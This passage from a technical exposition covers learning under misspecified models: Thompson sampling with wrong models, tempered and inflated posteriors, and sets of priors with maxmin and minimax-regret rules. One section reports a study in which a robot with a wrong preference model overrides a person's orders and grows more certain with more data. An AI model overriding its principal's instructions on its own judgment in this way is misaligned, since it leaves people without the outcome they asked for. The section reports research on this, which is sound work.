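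Esponda and Pouzo extended the definition to environments with several states in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015; journal version 2021). The equilibrium is a long-run distribution over pairs of states and actions, which the agent's policy and the true transition probabilities must reproduce. The same distribution determines how much each pair counts in measuring which model is closest to the true environment. In one example, an investor who overlooks a correlation between random shocks underestimates productivity and invests too little.

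With infinitely many states, an equilibrium may not exist. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives an example in which each state is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus noise. If the multiple is 1 or more, the state has no stable long-run distribution, so no equilibrium exists.

### Thompson sampling with two wrong models

Thompson sampling chooses its actions at random, which makes its long-run behaviour easier to classify. Dai and colleagues classified it for two actions and two models, where neither model has to be correct.

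Suppose the doctor measures each patient's improvement on a health scale, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. Model N predicts an average improvement of 1 from the new treatment and 0 from the old one. Model O predicts 0 from the new treatment and 2 from the old one. The doctor uses Thompson sampling, drawing a model from the posterior anew for each patient.

For each treatment, the drift Δ is the average change in the log-odds of N against O when the doctor uses that treatment once. It equals the divergence of O from the truth minus the divergence of N, so it is positive if N predicts that treatment's results better. With normal rewards of variance 1,

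Δ = (mean under N − mean under O) × (true mean − midpoint of the two)

This gives Δ_new = (true mean of the new treatment) − 0.5 and Δ_old = 2 × (1 − true mean of the old treatment). If the posterior probability of N is π, the doctor uses the new treatment with probability π, so the log-odds change on average by πΔ_new + (1 − π)Δ_old.

In the agreement case, the same treatment is best under both models. For example, O might predict 0.5 from the new treatment and 0 from the old one. The doctor then always uses the new treatment, and the posterior concentrates on the model that predicts its results better. If both predict equally well, the doctor's belief keeps swinging between near-certainty in one model and near-certainty in the other. Neither outcome affects the reward. The doctor loses the full difference between the treatments on every patient if the old one is actually better, and nothing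 otherwise.

The other cases arise when the best treatment differs between the two models, as with the original N and O. The table gives one example of each.

| Case | True means (new, old) | Δ_new | Δ_old | Long-run belief | Long-run loss per patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-confirming | 1.5, 1.2 | +1.0 | −0.4 | Certain of N or certain of O | 0 or 0.3 |
| Uniform dominance | 0.7, 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.2 | Certain of N | 0.2 |
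| Self-defeating | 0.3, 0.8 | −0.2 | +0.4 | Never settles | 0.33 |

In the **self-confirming** case, each model predicts well for the treatment it makes look best. The more the doctor believes N, the more they use the new treatment and the more evidence they collect for N. The same happens with O and the old treatment. Early chance results determine which model the doctor settles on, and a doctor who becomes certain of O loses 0.3 per patient from then on. The drifts balance at π = 0.4/1.4 = 0.29, and on either side of this point the belief tends to move further away from it. An appendix by Dai and colleagues also gives this formula as the probability of settling on N, but that conflicts with their main theorem, in which the probability depends on the starting belief.

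**Uniform dominance.** N predicts the results of both treatments better, so the log-odds in its favor rise whatever the doctor does. But N is wrong about which treatment is better and O is right, so the doctor ends up giving everyone the worse treatment. The average loss is zero only if the model that predicts better also recommends the best action.

In the self-defeating case, when the doctor relies on N, the new treatment does worse than N predicts, which favours O. When the doctor relies on O, the old treatment does worse than O predicts, which favours N. Dai and colleagues proved that the belief has a stable long-run distribution spread over all values between 0 and 1, so the doctor keeps using both treatments.

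The long-run share of each treatment follows from the drifts. The log-odds don't grow without limit in this case, so their average change must be zero. If *x* is the share of patients who get the new treatment, then

−0.2x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0

which gives *x* = 2/3. Two thirds of patients get the worse treatment, at a loss of 0.5 each, or 0.33 on average over all patients. The doctor can be very confident along the way. At odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of N, it takes about 12 more patients on average to bring the odds down to 100 to 1.

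Each proof uses the average drift of the log-odds. Under uniform dominance, this is always at least the smaller of the two drifts, so the log-odds grow in proportion to the number of patients. In the self-confirming case, the drift points away from the balance point, so the log-odds eventually leave every bounded range and never return. In the self-defeating case, the drift points towards the balance point and brings the log-odds back whenever they are far away.

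### More models and other decision rules

A larger family of models can stop the cycling without removing the loss. Suppose a seller's average sales are 15 − 2 × price, but the seller believes each unit increase in price reduces sales by only 1. It considers two models, 12 − price and 8 − price, for which the best prices are 6 and 4. At a price of 6 it sells 3 units, which is closer to the second model's prediction of 2 than to the first model's 6. At a price of 4 it sells 7, which is closer to the first model's 8 than to the second model's 4. Each price therefore produces evidence for the model under which the other price is best. Under Thompson sampling, the seller charges each price half the time and earns an average of 23.

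If the seller allows any intercept and maximises expected revenue, it settles on a price of 5. It then sells 5 units, exactly as the model 10 − price predicts, and earns 25. The best price is 3.75, which would earn 28.1. Dai and colleagues use the same kind of problem to show that a seller who underestimates customers' sensitivity to price can cycle under Thompson sampling. A seller who overestimates it can't cycle in this way, but may get stuck on the wrong price.

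With more than two models, the posterior usually eliminates some of them. The belief can keep moving among all *M* models only if some mixture of them makes the average drift zero in every direction. Dai and colleagues calculate that if the drifts are random and symmetric around zero, such a mixture exists with probability 2^(1−M), which is 1/2 for two models and about 0.2% for ten. The belief can still cycle among a few surviving models.

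A patient agent's beliefs can also fail to converge in an environment where a short-sighted agent's beliefs do, as Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) showed in *Active Learning with a Misspecified Prior*. This can happen in the doctor's self-defeating case if we add a third treatment that both models correctly expect to give an improvement of 0.9. A doctor who maximises immediate reward uses it whenever the probability of N is between 0.55 and 0.90. Its results don't change the belief, so the doctor keeps using it and gets 0.9 per patient.

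A sufficiently patient doctor never uses this treatment, because under each model some other treatment is better, and finding out which model is right seems worthwhile. The patient doctor keeps switching between the new and old treatments, again in a ratio of 2 to 1, and averages only 0.47. Patience makes an agent more likely to find the best action when its family of models is correct, but here it leads the agent to keep giving up reward for information that it misinterprets because its models are wrong.

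### A robot that learns what a person wants

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders. People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own preferences. A robot with a correct model of the person can recognise some of these mistakes, so it can do better than one that always obeys. This advantage can disappear if the robot is wrong about what the person cares about or how often they make mistakes.

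For example, suppose a person chooses between pairs of meals and orders the one they prefer 90% of the time. They prefer the cheaper meal in 70% of cases and the tastier, more expensive one in the rest. The robot's model includes price but not taste. About 66% of the orders are for the cheaper meal, so the robot concludes that the person wants cheap food and that their frequent orders for the expensive meal are mistakes. If it always brings the cheaper meal, it is right 70% of the time, compared with 90% if it obeys. Seeing more orders only makes the robot more certain. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience. They also study how a robot could start to detect that its model is wrong.

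### What more data can cure

Enough data on every action will correct a prior that includes the true environment but gives it too little weight, because on average the data never favor another environment over the true one. If the prior excludes the true environment, the agent's beliefs depend on how the data are divided among the actions as well as the total amount.

Consider the doctor in the self-confirming example who has become certain of O and gives everyone the old treatment. If the doctor starts giving the new treatment to a fixed share *x* of patients, the log-odds move towards N only if

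1.0x − 0.4(1 − x) > 0

which requires *x* to be above 2/7, or about 29%. With a smaller share, further experiments strengthen the wrong belief on average, even though each use of the new treatment counts against it. Under uniform dominance no share is large enough, since the results of both treatments favour N. In the self-defeating example, two thirds of patients still get the worse treatment after a million patients.

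Tempering the posterior makes each observation count for less, but it doesn't change the sign of either drift. In all three examples, the doctor needs a larger family of models. A prior that treats the two average improvements as separate unknown numbers, each with a wide normal distribution, includes the truth in every row of the table. With that prior, the doctor would learn which treatment is better from data on both.

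## Do tempered or widened posteriors help?

An agent whose models are all wrong can still become almost certain of one of them. One way to slow this down is to make the agent trust its data less. A tempered posterior does so by raising the likelihood, the probability of the data under each model, to a power η:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting η = 0 makes the agent ignore the data. With η = 0.5, each observation counts half as much as it would under Bayes' rule.

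Suppose a doctor has the prior Beta(50, 50) for a new treatment's recovery rate, and 80 of the first 100 patients recover. At η = 1 the posterior is Beta(130, 70), with a mean of 0.65. At η = 0.5 the data count as only 40 recoveries and 10 failures, so the posterior is Beta(90, 60), with a mean of 0.60. Tempering makes the posterior wider, but it also moves the mean further from the observed rate of 0.80, because the prior still counts in full.

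These two effects can work against each other in Thompson sampling. Suppose the doctor knows that a rival treatment works for 70% of patients. Thompson sampling then uses the new treatment only when the success rate it draws for that treatment is above 0.70. The last row of the table halves all the counts, including the prior's, which widens the posterior without moving its mean.

| Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of using the new treatment |
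| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, Beta(130, 70) | 0.65 | 0.034 | 7% |
| Tempered, Beta(90, 60) | 0.60 | 0.040 | 0.5% |
| Widened, Beta(65, 35) | 0.65 | 0.047 | 15% |

If the new treatment works for 80% of patients, tempering makes the doctor much less likely to use the better treatment. But under a uniform prior, tempering leaves the posterior mean at about 0.79 and raises the standard deviation from 0.040 to 0.056. Tempering therefore mainly adds exploration when the prior is weak, whereas it mainly preserves a strong prior.

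### When the likelihood is wrong

Tempering is exactly right in some cases. Suppose a clerk enters every patient twice, so that a doctor's 100 records describe only 50 patients, 40 of whom recovered. If the doctor applies Bayes' rule as though the records were 100 independent results, she will be overconfident. Tempering with η = 0.5 and a uniform prior gives her Beta(41, 11), the correct posterior for 50 patients.

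The error is usually harder to see. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) toss a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they draw *x* uniformly between −1 and 1 and set *y* to noise centered on 0. On tails, they set both *x* and *y* to exactly 0. They fit polynomials of degree up to 50, assuming the noise is equally strong at every *x*.

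The best curve is the flat line at 0, which has substantial prior weight and passes exactly through half the points. Yet after 100 points, about 50 of them at (0, 0), the standard posterior overfits and predicts new points badly. In the paper's experiments, the posterior moved towards increasingly complex models as the sample grew. The standard posterior worked very well when the points at (0, 0) were left out.

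The problem comes from mixing models. Each candidate has the same noise level at every *x*. But a mixture of wiggly curves that agree near 0 and disagree elsewhere gives narrow predictions at 0 and wide ones elsewhere, which resembles the data. The mixture can therefore have a lower log loss than the best single model, even though its average curve is poor.

Grünwald's SafeBayes method chooses η from the data. For each candidate η, it tests how well the tempered posterior predicts each data point from the points before it, scoring the models separately and averaging their losses. Suppose two equally weighted models give a patient recovery probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the patient recovers. The mixture's prediction is 0.5, with a log loss of 0.69, but the average of the models' separate losses is 1.20. Averaging the losses therefore penalises a posterior spread over models that disagree.

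In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. Grünwald and van Ommen tested four versions of SafeBayes. Three consistently beat standard Bayes when the model was wrong, and one was uncompetitive. They also tried choosing η by Bayesian methods, but this tempered the posterior far too little.

Their evidence comes from simulations, and they leave open how often real data cause the same problem. The simulated data points are also independent, unlike an agent's. Tempering also doesn't stop the cycling between wrong models described in the previous section.

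### Thompson sampling with a tempered posterior

For bandits, Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling using Fractional Posteriors*, proved that Thompson sampling with η below 1 has logarithmic fixed-environment regret. The proof doesn't need a posterior with a convenient formula, so it allows priors such as mixtures of normal distributions. The main term of the bound is proportional to 1/*C*(η), where for normal rewards with variance 1

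C(η) = (1 − η) · min(2η, 1 − η) / 16

This factor is 36 at η = 1/3, 1,600 at η = 0.9, and infinite at η = 1. This growth comes from the method of proof, since average regret in the paper's experiments was usually lowest at η = 1.

The theorem also has a restrictive condition on the prior, although the paper calls its conditions very mild. The condition limits how much prior weight rings further out can have relative to a small interval around the true mean. For normal rewards with variance 1, a prior that is flat near the true mean gives the first ring at least 2.4 times the weight of the interval. The theorem allows only about 0.04 times, so as stated it doesn't cover this ordinary case.

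The experiments are more informative about wrong priors. The agent gave each of 5,000 patients one of two treatments whose success rates differed by 0.02, so its regret could not exceed 100. The informative priors were equivalent to 100 observations per arm. "Tempered" means η = 0.25, except in the last figure, which is typical of η between 0.2 and 0.5.

| Prior | Mean regret, η = 1 | Mean regret, tempered | 95th percentile, η = 1 | 95th percentile, tempered |
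| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 27.2 | 33.7 | 81.9 | 58.9 |
| Favours the better arm | about 22 | about 22 | 59.2 | 41.2 |
| Favours the worse arm | 36.7 | 51.2 | 89.3 | about 74 |

With the wrong prior, tempering raised average regret by 40%, because the prior dominated for longer. But it also improved the worst runs, where a standard posterior narrows too soon after early bad luck and the agent stays with the worse arm. Jaiswal and colleagues therefore recommend an η near 1 for a designer who doubts the prior and cares about average reward, and an η between 0.2 and 0.5 for one who mainly fears a bad run.

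This protection depends on the problem. With eight arms, two of them nearly equal, tempering reduced the number of times the worst runs chose the close runner-up. But the agent also chose the six clearly bad arms more often, and the 95th percentile of total regret rose.

### Why many unknowns can require a wider posterior

Zhu and colleagues studied a linear bandit, in which each action sets the weights on *d* unknown coefficients. Known worst-case guarantees for Thompson sampling in this setting require multiplying the posterior's standard deviation by about √*d*. *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) shows that this inflation is necessary in general.

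Suppose there are 100 coefficients and the agent's estimate of each is off by about one posterior standard deviation. The total error is then about √100 = 10 standard deviations long. A random draw from the posterior is also about 10 standard deviations from the estimate, but in a random direction, so it moves only about one standard deviation along the direction of the error.

Suppose the agent can choose between an action worth exactly 0 and one that points in the direction of the error. The second action is worth +5 posterior standard deviations, but the agent estimates its value at −5. Thompson sampling chooses it only if a draw is at least 5 standard deviations above the estimate, which happens about once in 3.5 million rounds. The agent learns nothing from the first action, so its estimate doesn't improve in the meantime. If the posterior's standard deviation is made ten times as large,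 a draw only has to be half of the new standard deviation above the estimate, which happens 31% of the time.

Setting this trap requires knowing the agent's error, but Hamidi and Bayati also built traps in advance for agents with a wrong prior or a wrong noise level. In one case, the agent assumes noise with variance 1, but the rewards have no noise. It observes two coefficients once each, then observes the better-looking one a second time. Because it expects noise, it has shrunk its first estimates too far towards zero, and the second observation raises its estimate of the coefficient it chose. On average, the sum of the two estimates ends up about 0.054 too high.

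With 10,000 such pairs, these small errors add up while chance errors largely cancel. Suppose the agent is then offered an action that weights every coefficient by −1/100. It underestimates this action's value by 5.4 on average, although its draws have a standard deviation of only 0.9. More precise data did not prevent this error, because the agent was wrong about how precise they were. Hamidi and Bayati prove that in such cases regret can grow linearly for a number of rounds that is exponential in *d*.

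Inflation can increase regret. Ignoring logarithms, Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret is of order *d*√*T* when its assumptions are right, while the worst-case guarantee with inflation is of order *d*√(*dT*), which is ten times as large for *d* = 100 coefficients. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, obtain the same rate by tempering with an η proportional to 1/*d*. They also prove that regret with such an η can grow this fast. Hamidi and Bayati show that much less inflation is enough if the best actions point in sufficiently varied directions.

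Jaiswal and colleagues describe tempering and inflation as the same procedure in linear bandits. The two are identical under a flat prior, but under any other prior tempering also moves the posterior mean towards the prior mean. With η = 1/100, a prior worth 10 observations outweighs the data until the agent has 1,000 observations. Inflation widens the posterior without moving its mean, so it is the better choice for a designer who doubts the prior. *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors* (2026) applies tempering to Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions.

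### Tilting the posterior towards high rewards

Tong Zhang's Feel-Good Thompson sampling favours optimistic models directly, by multiplying each model's weight in every round by a factor that grows with the highest expected reward available under that model. According to Jaiswal and colleagues' 2026 paper, the method's regret bound matches the lower bound for linear bandits, so it doesn't have the extra factor of √*d*.

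The one-try example shows how this differs from tempering. Suppose the agent gives the good case a probability of 0.0001. Standard Thompson sampling needs 10,000 rounds on average to try the arm. Tempering doesn't change this, because the known arm's rewards are equally likely in both cases. If the tilt is e^(0.1 × highest reward) per round, the odds of the good case rise by about 5% each round and become even after 184 rounds. Jaiswal and colleagues' theorem excludes such problems, because it requires actions that help distinguish between models.

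A constant tilt can also lose reward indefinitely. Suppose the old treatment works for 55% of patients and the new one works for 30%, but the doctor only knows that the new one's rate is either 70% or 30%. The same tilt adds 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 to the log-odds of the 70% model for every patient, while each patient who takes the new treatment subtracts 0.339 on average. These balance when about 4% of patients get the new treatment, so the doctor keeps giving some patients the worse treatment. The designer has to make the tilt weaker for longer horizons.

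### Errors in computing the posterior

Even with the right prior and likelihood, an agent usually has to approximate its posterior. Hamidi and Bayati cite a 2019 result by Phan and colleagues that Thompson sampling can have linear regret if the approximation error stays constant.

For example, suppose a program recomputes the posterior in every round but drops any hypothesis with a weight below 0.1. In the one-try example with *p* = 0.09, it drops the good case. The approximate posterior is within 0.09 of the exact one in total variation distance, but the agent never tries the arm and loses 0.5 in every round if the arm is good. Tempering can't help, because a weight of zero stays at zero. If the agent instead picks one of the two arms at random every hundredth round, it tries the unknown arm after about 200 rounds on average and can explore less often after that.

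Adding random choices doesn't help when the agent already explores too much. If the program never lets a weight fall below 0.05, for example, the agent keeps trying a bad arm in 5% of rounds, and more exploration adds to the loss.

### Colder posteriors in deep Q-learning

In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates the future reward of each action, and a Bayesian version keeps a posterior over the network's weights. *Priors Matter* tests the effect of narrowing this posterior. The paper raises the product of the prior and the likelihood to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature. A *T* below 1 narrows the posterior around the same peak, and *T* = 0 leaves only the peak.

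The researchers tested temperatures from 0 to 1 on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and on Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration. Colder posteriors did better on both, even in the MinAtar game Breakout, for which the researchers had tuned the agent's other settings at *T* = 1. The paper shows the gains as learning curves and doesn't give a summary figure for their size.

The agent in these experiments had both a poor prior and a poor likelihood, so this result does not necessarily contradict the case for wider posteriors. Designers usually give network weights a normal prior, but in ordinary Q-learning networks trained on 18 benchmark tasks, extreme weights were more common than they would be under a normal distribution. A Laplace distribution fitted better. At four standard deviations from zero, its density is about 18 times that of a normal distribution with the same variance.

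Replacing the normal prior with a Laplace prior improved the agent at *T* = 1 without retuning. A prior learned from the networks trained on tasks outside MinAtar did better still, nearly closing the gap between *T* = 1 and *T* = 0 in SpaceInvaders, Freeway and Asterix, but it had little effect at *T* = 0. So cooling helped at least partly because it compensated for a bad prior, and the designer can get much of the same benefit by improving the prior instead.

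Correcting the likelihood was less successful. The usual likelihood assumes that errors in the value estimates follow a normal distribution, and statistical tests rejected this in every environment. The researchers then fitted an error distribution to each game using an agent they had already trained. With this likelihood and the learned prior, *T* = 1 beat *T* = 0 in every game except Asterix, where the agent learned nothing. But these agents performed much worse than agents with only the learned prior. The researchers suggest that the fitted likelihood, which has a very sharp peak, makes the network hard to train.

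### Matching the device to the error

Tempering helps when the data are less informative than the likelihood implies. Inflating the posterior helps when an error is spread over many coefficients and the agent's draws rarely correct it. Feel-Good Thompson sampling helps when the agent is too pessimistic about actions it hasn't tried. Forced exploration can make up for an approximation that drops good options. Cooling helps when the posterior is too wide, although in deep Q-learning a better prior reduced the need for it.

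If the prior itself is in doubt, the designer should weaken it rather than temper the likelihood. For example, the doctor's prior for the new treatment is Beta(10, 20), but the treatment works for 70% of patients. Thompson sampling has a 0.8% chance of giving it to the first patient, and tempering doesn't change this because there are no data yet. Once colleagues publish their results, tempering slows the correction. The doctor's posterior mean passes the old treatment's success rate of 0.55 after 44 patients at η = 1, but only after 87 at η = 0.5.

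Halving the prior's counts to Beta(5, 10) raises the first probability to 4.3% and reduces the number of reported patients needed to 22. Trial designers similarly discount historical data by tempering the likelihood of the old results, which weakens the prior, while the new results count in full.

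## How does an agent learn and act with a set of priors?

A designer who weakens a doubtful prior must still defend a single prior. In the one-try example with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent tries the unknown arm if its probability *p* that the arm is good is 0.10, but not if it is 0.09. Few designers could justify choosing one number over the other. If a designer can say only that *p* is between 0.05 and 0.30, the agent can keep every prior in that range and consider them all when it acts. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a credal set if it is closed and convex. A convex set includes every mixture of its members.

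A Bayesian can object that the designer should average over the range, but the designer would then have to justify the weights. If all values from 0.05 to 0.30 are equally plausible, the average is 0.175 and the agent should try the arm. If enough of the weight is near 0.05, the average falls below the threshold of 1/11, or about 0.091, and the agent shouldn't try it.

People also make choices that no single prior can explain. In Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or green" than on "red or green". The first choice implies that the probability of blue is below 1/3, and the second implies that it is above 1/3. A set of priors allows both choices, because the person can judge each bet by a different member of the set.

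### Worst-case reward and worst-case regret

The best-known rule for acting on a set *C* of priors comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. The agent values each policy at its lowest expected reward,

value(π) = min over P in C of E_P[ total reward of π ]

and picks the policy with the highest value. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this maxmin rule from axioms about preferences. One of them, uncertainty aversion, holds that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Another, certainty independence, holds that mixing two options with the same guaranteed outcome doesn't change which is better. If a person's choices satisfy all the axioms, they determine the set *C* uniquely.

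An agent using minimax regret instead calculates each policy's Bayesian regret under every prior in the same set and picks the policy whose highest regret is lowest. In the one-try example, never trying the arm loses 5 if it is good, and trying it loses 0.5 if it is bad.

| Policy | Expected reward, p = 0.05 | Expected reward, p = 0.30 | Regret, p = 0.05 | Regret, p = 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
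| Never try | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Try at once | 4.775 | 6.15 | 0.475 | 0.35 |

The maxmin agent compares 5 with 4.775 and never tries the arm, so it never learns whether the arm is good. It behaves like a Bayesian with *p* = 0.05, and would still do so if the designer raised the upper limit from 0.30 to 0.99. A Bayesian would have tried the arm under 84% of the range of priors in the set, so using the set makes incomplete learning more likely here.

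The minimax-regret agent's worst-case regret is 1.5 if it never tries the arm and 0.475 if it does, so it tries the arm and learns whether it is good. If the pessimistic end of the range is right and only 5 of 100 arms are good, an agent that always tries collects 22.5 less reward over those arms than one that never does.

Minimax regret can't help if every prior in the set is too pessimistic. With a range of 0.05 to 0.09, the worst regrets are 0.45 for never trying the arm and 0.475 for trying it, so the agent doesn't try it. But the rule does account for how much a mistake would lose. If trying a bad arm also destroyed the known arm, the worst regret of trying would be 0.95 × 5 = 4.75, and an agent with the original range would leave the arm alone. One theoretical objection is that the ranking of two policies can depend on which other policies are available, because regret is measured against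 the best available policy.

A more cautious approach is to recommend a policy only if it is at least as good as the alternative under every prior. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice that passes this test "objectively rational", and one that follows maxmin "subjectively rational". In the one-try example, neither policy passes the test, because trying is better for *p* above 0.091 and worse below it. Maxmin still chooses between them by comparing their expected values under each policy's worst-case prior.

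Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a compromise in 2005, known as the smooth model. The agent gives each prior *i* a weight *wᵢ* and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ · φ( expected reward under prior i )

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the agent averages the priors as a Bayesian would. The more sharply φ bends downwards, the more the worst priors count, and maxmin is the extreme case. Take equal weights on *p* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.30, and φ(x) = −e^(−ax). The agent tries the arm if *a* is below about 3 and doesn't if *a* is larger. The smooth model avoids letting one extreme prior decide everything, but it requires the weights that the designer felt unable to give, as well as a value for *a*.

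### Updating every prior

When data arrive, the agent can apply Bayes' rule to each prior separately. Whether the resulting posteriors converge to one another depends on which priors the set contains.

Peter Walley's imprecise model for success rates is a simple example. The doctor starts with all Beta priors worth two imaginary patients, so α + β = 2 and the mean can be anywhere between 0 and 1. After *k* recoveries among *n* patients, the posterior means range from

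k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2)

After 7 of 10 patients recover on the new treatment, the estimates of its recovery rate range from 7/12 to 9/12, or 0.58 to 0.75. The new treatment therefore already looks better than the old one, with its 55% recovery rate, under every prior in the set. After 70 of 100 patients recover, the range narrows to 0.69 to 0.71. The width of the range after *n* patients is 2/(*n* + 2), regardless of how many recover.

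This works because no prior in the set carries more weight than data from two patients. Suppose the doctor is also unsure how strong the prior should be, and includes every Beta distribution. One of these has a mean of 0.01 and as much weight as data from a million patients. After 7 recoveries in 10, its mean is still about 0.01. However much data the doctor collects, some prior in the set is strong enough that its mean barely moves. The range of means therefore stays at 0 to 1 forever, even though a doctor using any single one of these priors would eventually learn the recovery rate. To avoid this, the designer has to limit how strong the priors can be, which is itself a substantial assumption.

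Even with Walley's set, a maxmin doctor has no reason to try the new treatment. Some priors in the set put its mean recovery rate close to 0, so under those priors a trial has almost no value, and the doctor stays with the old treatment. The doctor can still learn quickly from other people's data. If colleagues publish results in which 70% of patients recover, the lower end of the doctor's range of estimates passes 0.55 at the eighth reported patient, while the estimate of a doctor with the single prior Beta(10, 20) passes it at the 44th.

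### Plans the agent later rejects

A Bayesian who makes a plan and then updates by Bayes' rule has no reason to abandon the plan, but an agent with a set of priors may have one. *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) shows this with Ellsberg's urn. Someone draws a ball and first tells the agent only whether it is green. The agent is sure that red has a probability of 1/3 and thinks that blue has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. It uses maxmin to choose between two bets that each pay 1 for a win. The last column of the table is for a larger set of priors, explained below.

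| Bet | Worst case before the news | Worst case after "not green" | Worst case before the news, larger set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red or green | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Blue or green | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Before learning whether the ball is green, the agent prefers "blue or green" to "red or green", because exactly 60 balls win the first bet. If it learns that the ball isn't green, the bets become bets on blue and on red, and it prefers red. If the ball is green, both bets win. The agent therefore chooses "blue or green" while knowing that it will later like "red or green" at least as much, and more if the ball isn't green.

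An agent that plans by solving a Bellman equation works backwards and assumes that it will carry out the later steps of its plan. Epstein and Schneider identified rectangular sets of priors as the ones that make this assumption safe. Each prior consists of beliefs about the next piece of news and beliefs about what follows each possible piece of news. A set is rectangular if combining the first part of any member with the later parts of any other members always gives a member of the set.

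The original set for the urn isn't rectangular. It includes a prior under which "not green" has probability 5/6, and another under which red has probability 2/3 given "not green", but no prior with both features. Adding all such combinations gives the larger set in the last column. With that set, the agent prefers "red or green" from the start and never changes its mind.

Under some basic axioms, Epstein and Schneider proved that an agent with maxmin preferences at every step plans consistently if and only if its set is rectangular and it updates every prior by Bayes' rule. The value of a plan then satisfies

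V(now) = min over next-step beliefs P of E_P[ reward now + γ · V(next step) ]

which is a Bellman equation with a minimum over beliefs. The designer can choose any set of beliefs about the next step at each point, and these determine a unique rectangular set.

But the larger set needed for consistency contains a prior that gives red a probability of 5/6 × 2/3 = 5/9, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is problematic in this case, but argue that the conflict doesn't arise in many economic models, where it is natural to describe beliefs one step at a time.

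Minimax regret can also produce plans that the agent later rejects. In the one-try example, an agent that may choose at random can lower its worst regret from 0.475 to 0.455 by trying the arm with probability 10/11 and otherwise never trying it. But if the draw comes out as "never", the agent faces the same problem in the next round with the same set of priors. If it applies the rule again, it will make a new draw instead of keeping to its plan.

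### When evidence widens the set

Updating can leave the agent less certain than before, whatever it observes. Seidenfeld and Wasserman analysed this effect in 1993 under the name dilation.

Suppose a fair coin decided whether a patient got drug A or drug B. Before the toss, a nurse guessed which drug it would be. The doctor doesn't know how the nurse guesses, and thinks the probability that the guess was A could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The guess didn't affect the coin, so the doctor's probability that the patient got drug A is exactly 1/2.

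The doctor now learns that the nurse guessed right. If *g* is the probability that the guess was A, Bayes' rule gives

P(drug A | right) = ½g / ( ½g + ½(1 − g) ) = g

so the probability of drug A now ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. If the doctor had learned that the guess was wrong, the probability would be 1 − *g*, which has the same range. Either report turns a precise 1/2 into near-ignorance.

Updating on the report is sensible under each individual prior. With *g* = 0.9, a right guess is good evidence for drug A, and with *g* = 0.1, it is good evidence for drug B, but the doctor doesn't know which drug it supports.

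A maxmin doctor would pay 0.40 for a bet that pays 1 if the patient got drug A, but only 0.10 after hearing either report, so the doctor may prefer not to hear the report. With a rectangular set of priors, the doctor values the bet at 0.10 from the start. This removes the conflict but makes the doctor extremely pessimistic about a fair coin.

### Dropping priors that explain the data poorly

An agent with a wide set of priors can avoid paralysis by removing members as evidence accumulates. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) models such an agent. The agent starts with a set of priors over the features it hopes to learn, and a set of likelihoods for influences it doesn't expect to understand. A "theory" combines one prior with a sequence of likelihoods, one for each past observation. After every observation, the agent calculates the probability of the data under each theory,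 and keeps only the theories for which this is at least α times the highest value. It then applies Bayes' rule to the theories it kept. A rejected theory can return later, because the agent tests the full set each time.

Suppose the doctor's set contains, for every possible success rate, a prior that is completely certain of that rate. Bayes' rule can't change any of these priors, so the doctor can learn only by discarding some of them, and without the test the range stays at 0 to 1. With α = 0.1, the doctor keeps only rates between about 0.37 and 0.93 after 7 recoveries in 10, and between about 0.60 and 0.79 after 70 in 100.

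Epstein and Schneider illustrate the role of the likelihoods with a sequence of urns, each holding five black or white balls. A single coin toss sets the colour of one ball, the "coin ball", in every urn. A different administrator picks the other four balls for each urn and must include at least one of each colour. The agent sees one draw from each urn. At first it gives the coin ball a probability of 1/2 of being black. One black draw turns this single probability into a range from 4/7 to 2/3, depending on which balls the administrator picked. After five draws, three of them black, the range is 0.4 to 0.8 with α = 0.1.

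If 60% of draws are black in the long run, a black coin ball explains this easily. A white one could explain it only if every administrator had put in three black balls. The test eventually makes the agent certain that the coin ball is black, whereas without it the agent would take both explanations seriously forever. Even then, the agent can only place the probability that the next draw is black between 2/5 and 4/5, because the next administrator might choose anything.

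The general theorem assumes that the fixed feature has finitely many possible values and that one of them explains the long-run frequencies best. At least one prior must give that value positive weight, and any prior that does must give it at least some fixed minimum. The minimum excludes sets containing priors that need ever more data to favor that value. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity* (Zimper and Ma) studies an agent that also drops implausible priors but may remain uncertain permanently, even with a single urn. A "stubbornness" parameter sets how much worse than the best prior another can be before the agent drops it.

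An investor in Epstein and Schneider's paper shows how a shrinking set changes behaviour. Leaving aside the part that she can never learn, her range for the average monthly return is the past average plus or minus

σ · √(−2 log α) / √t

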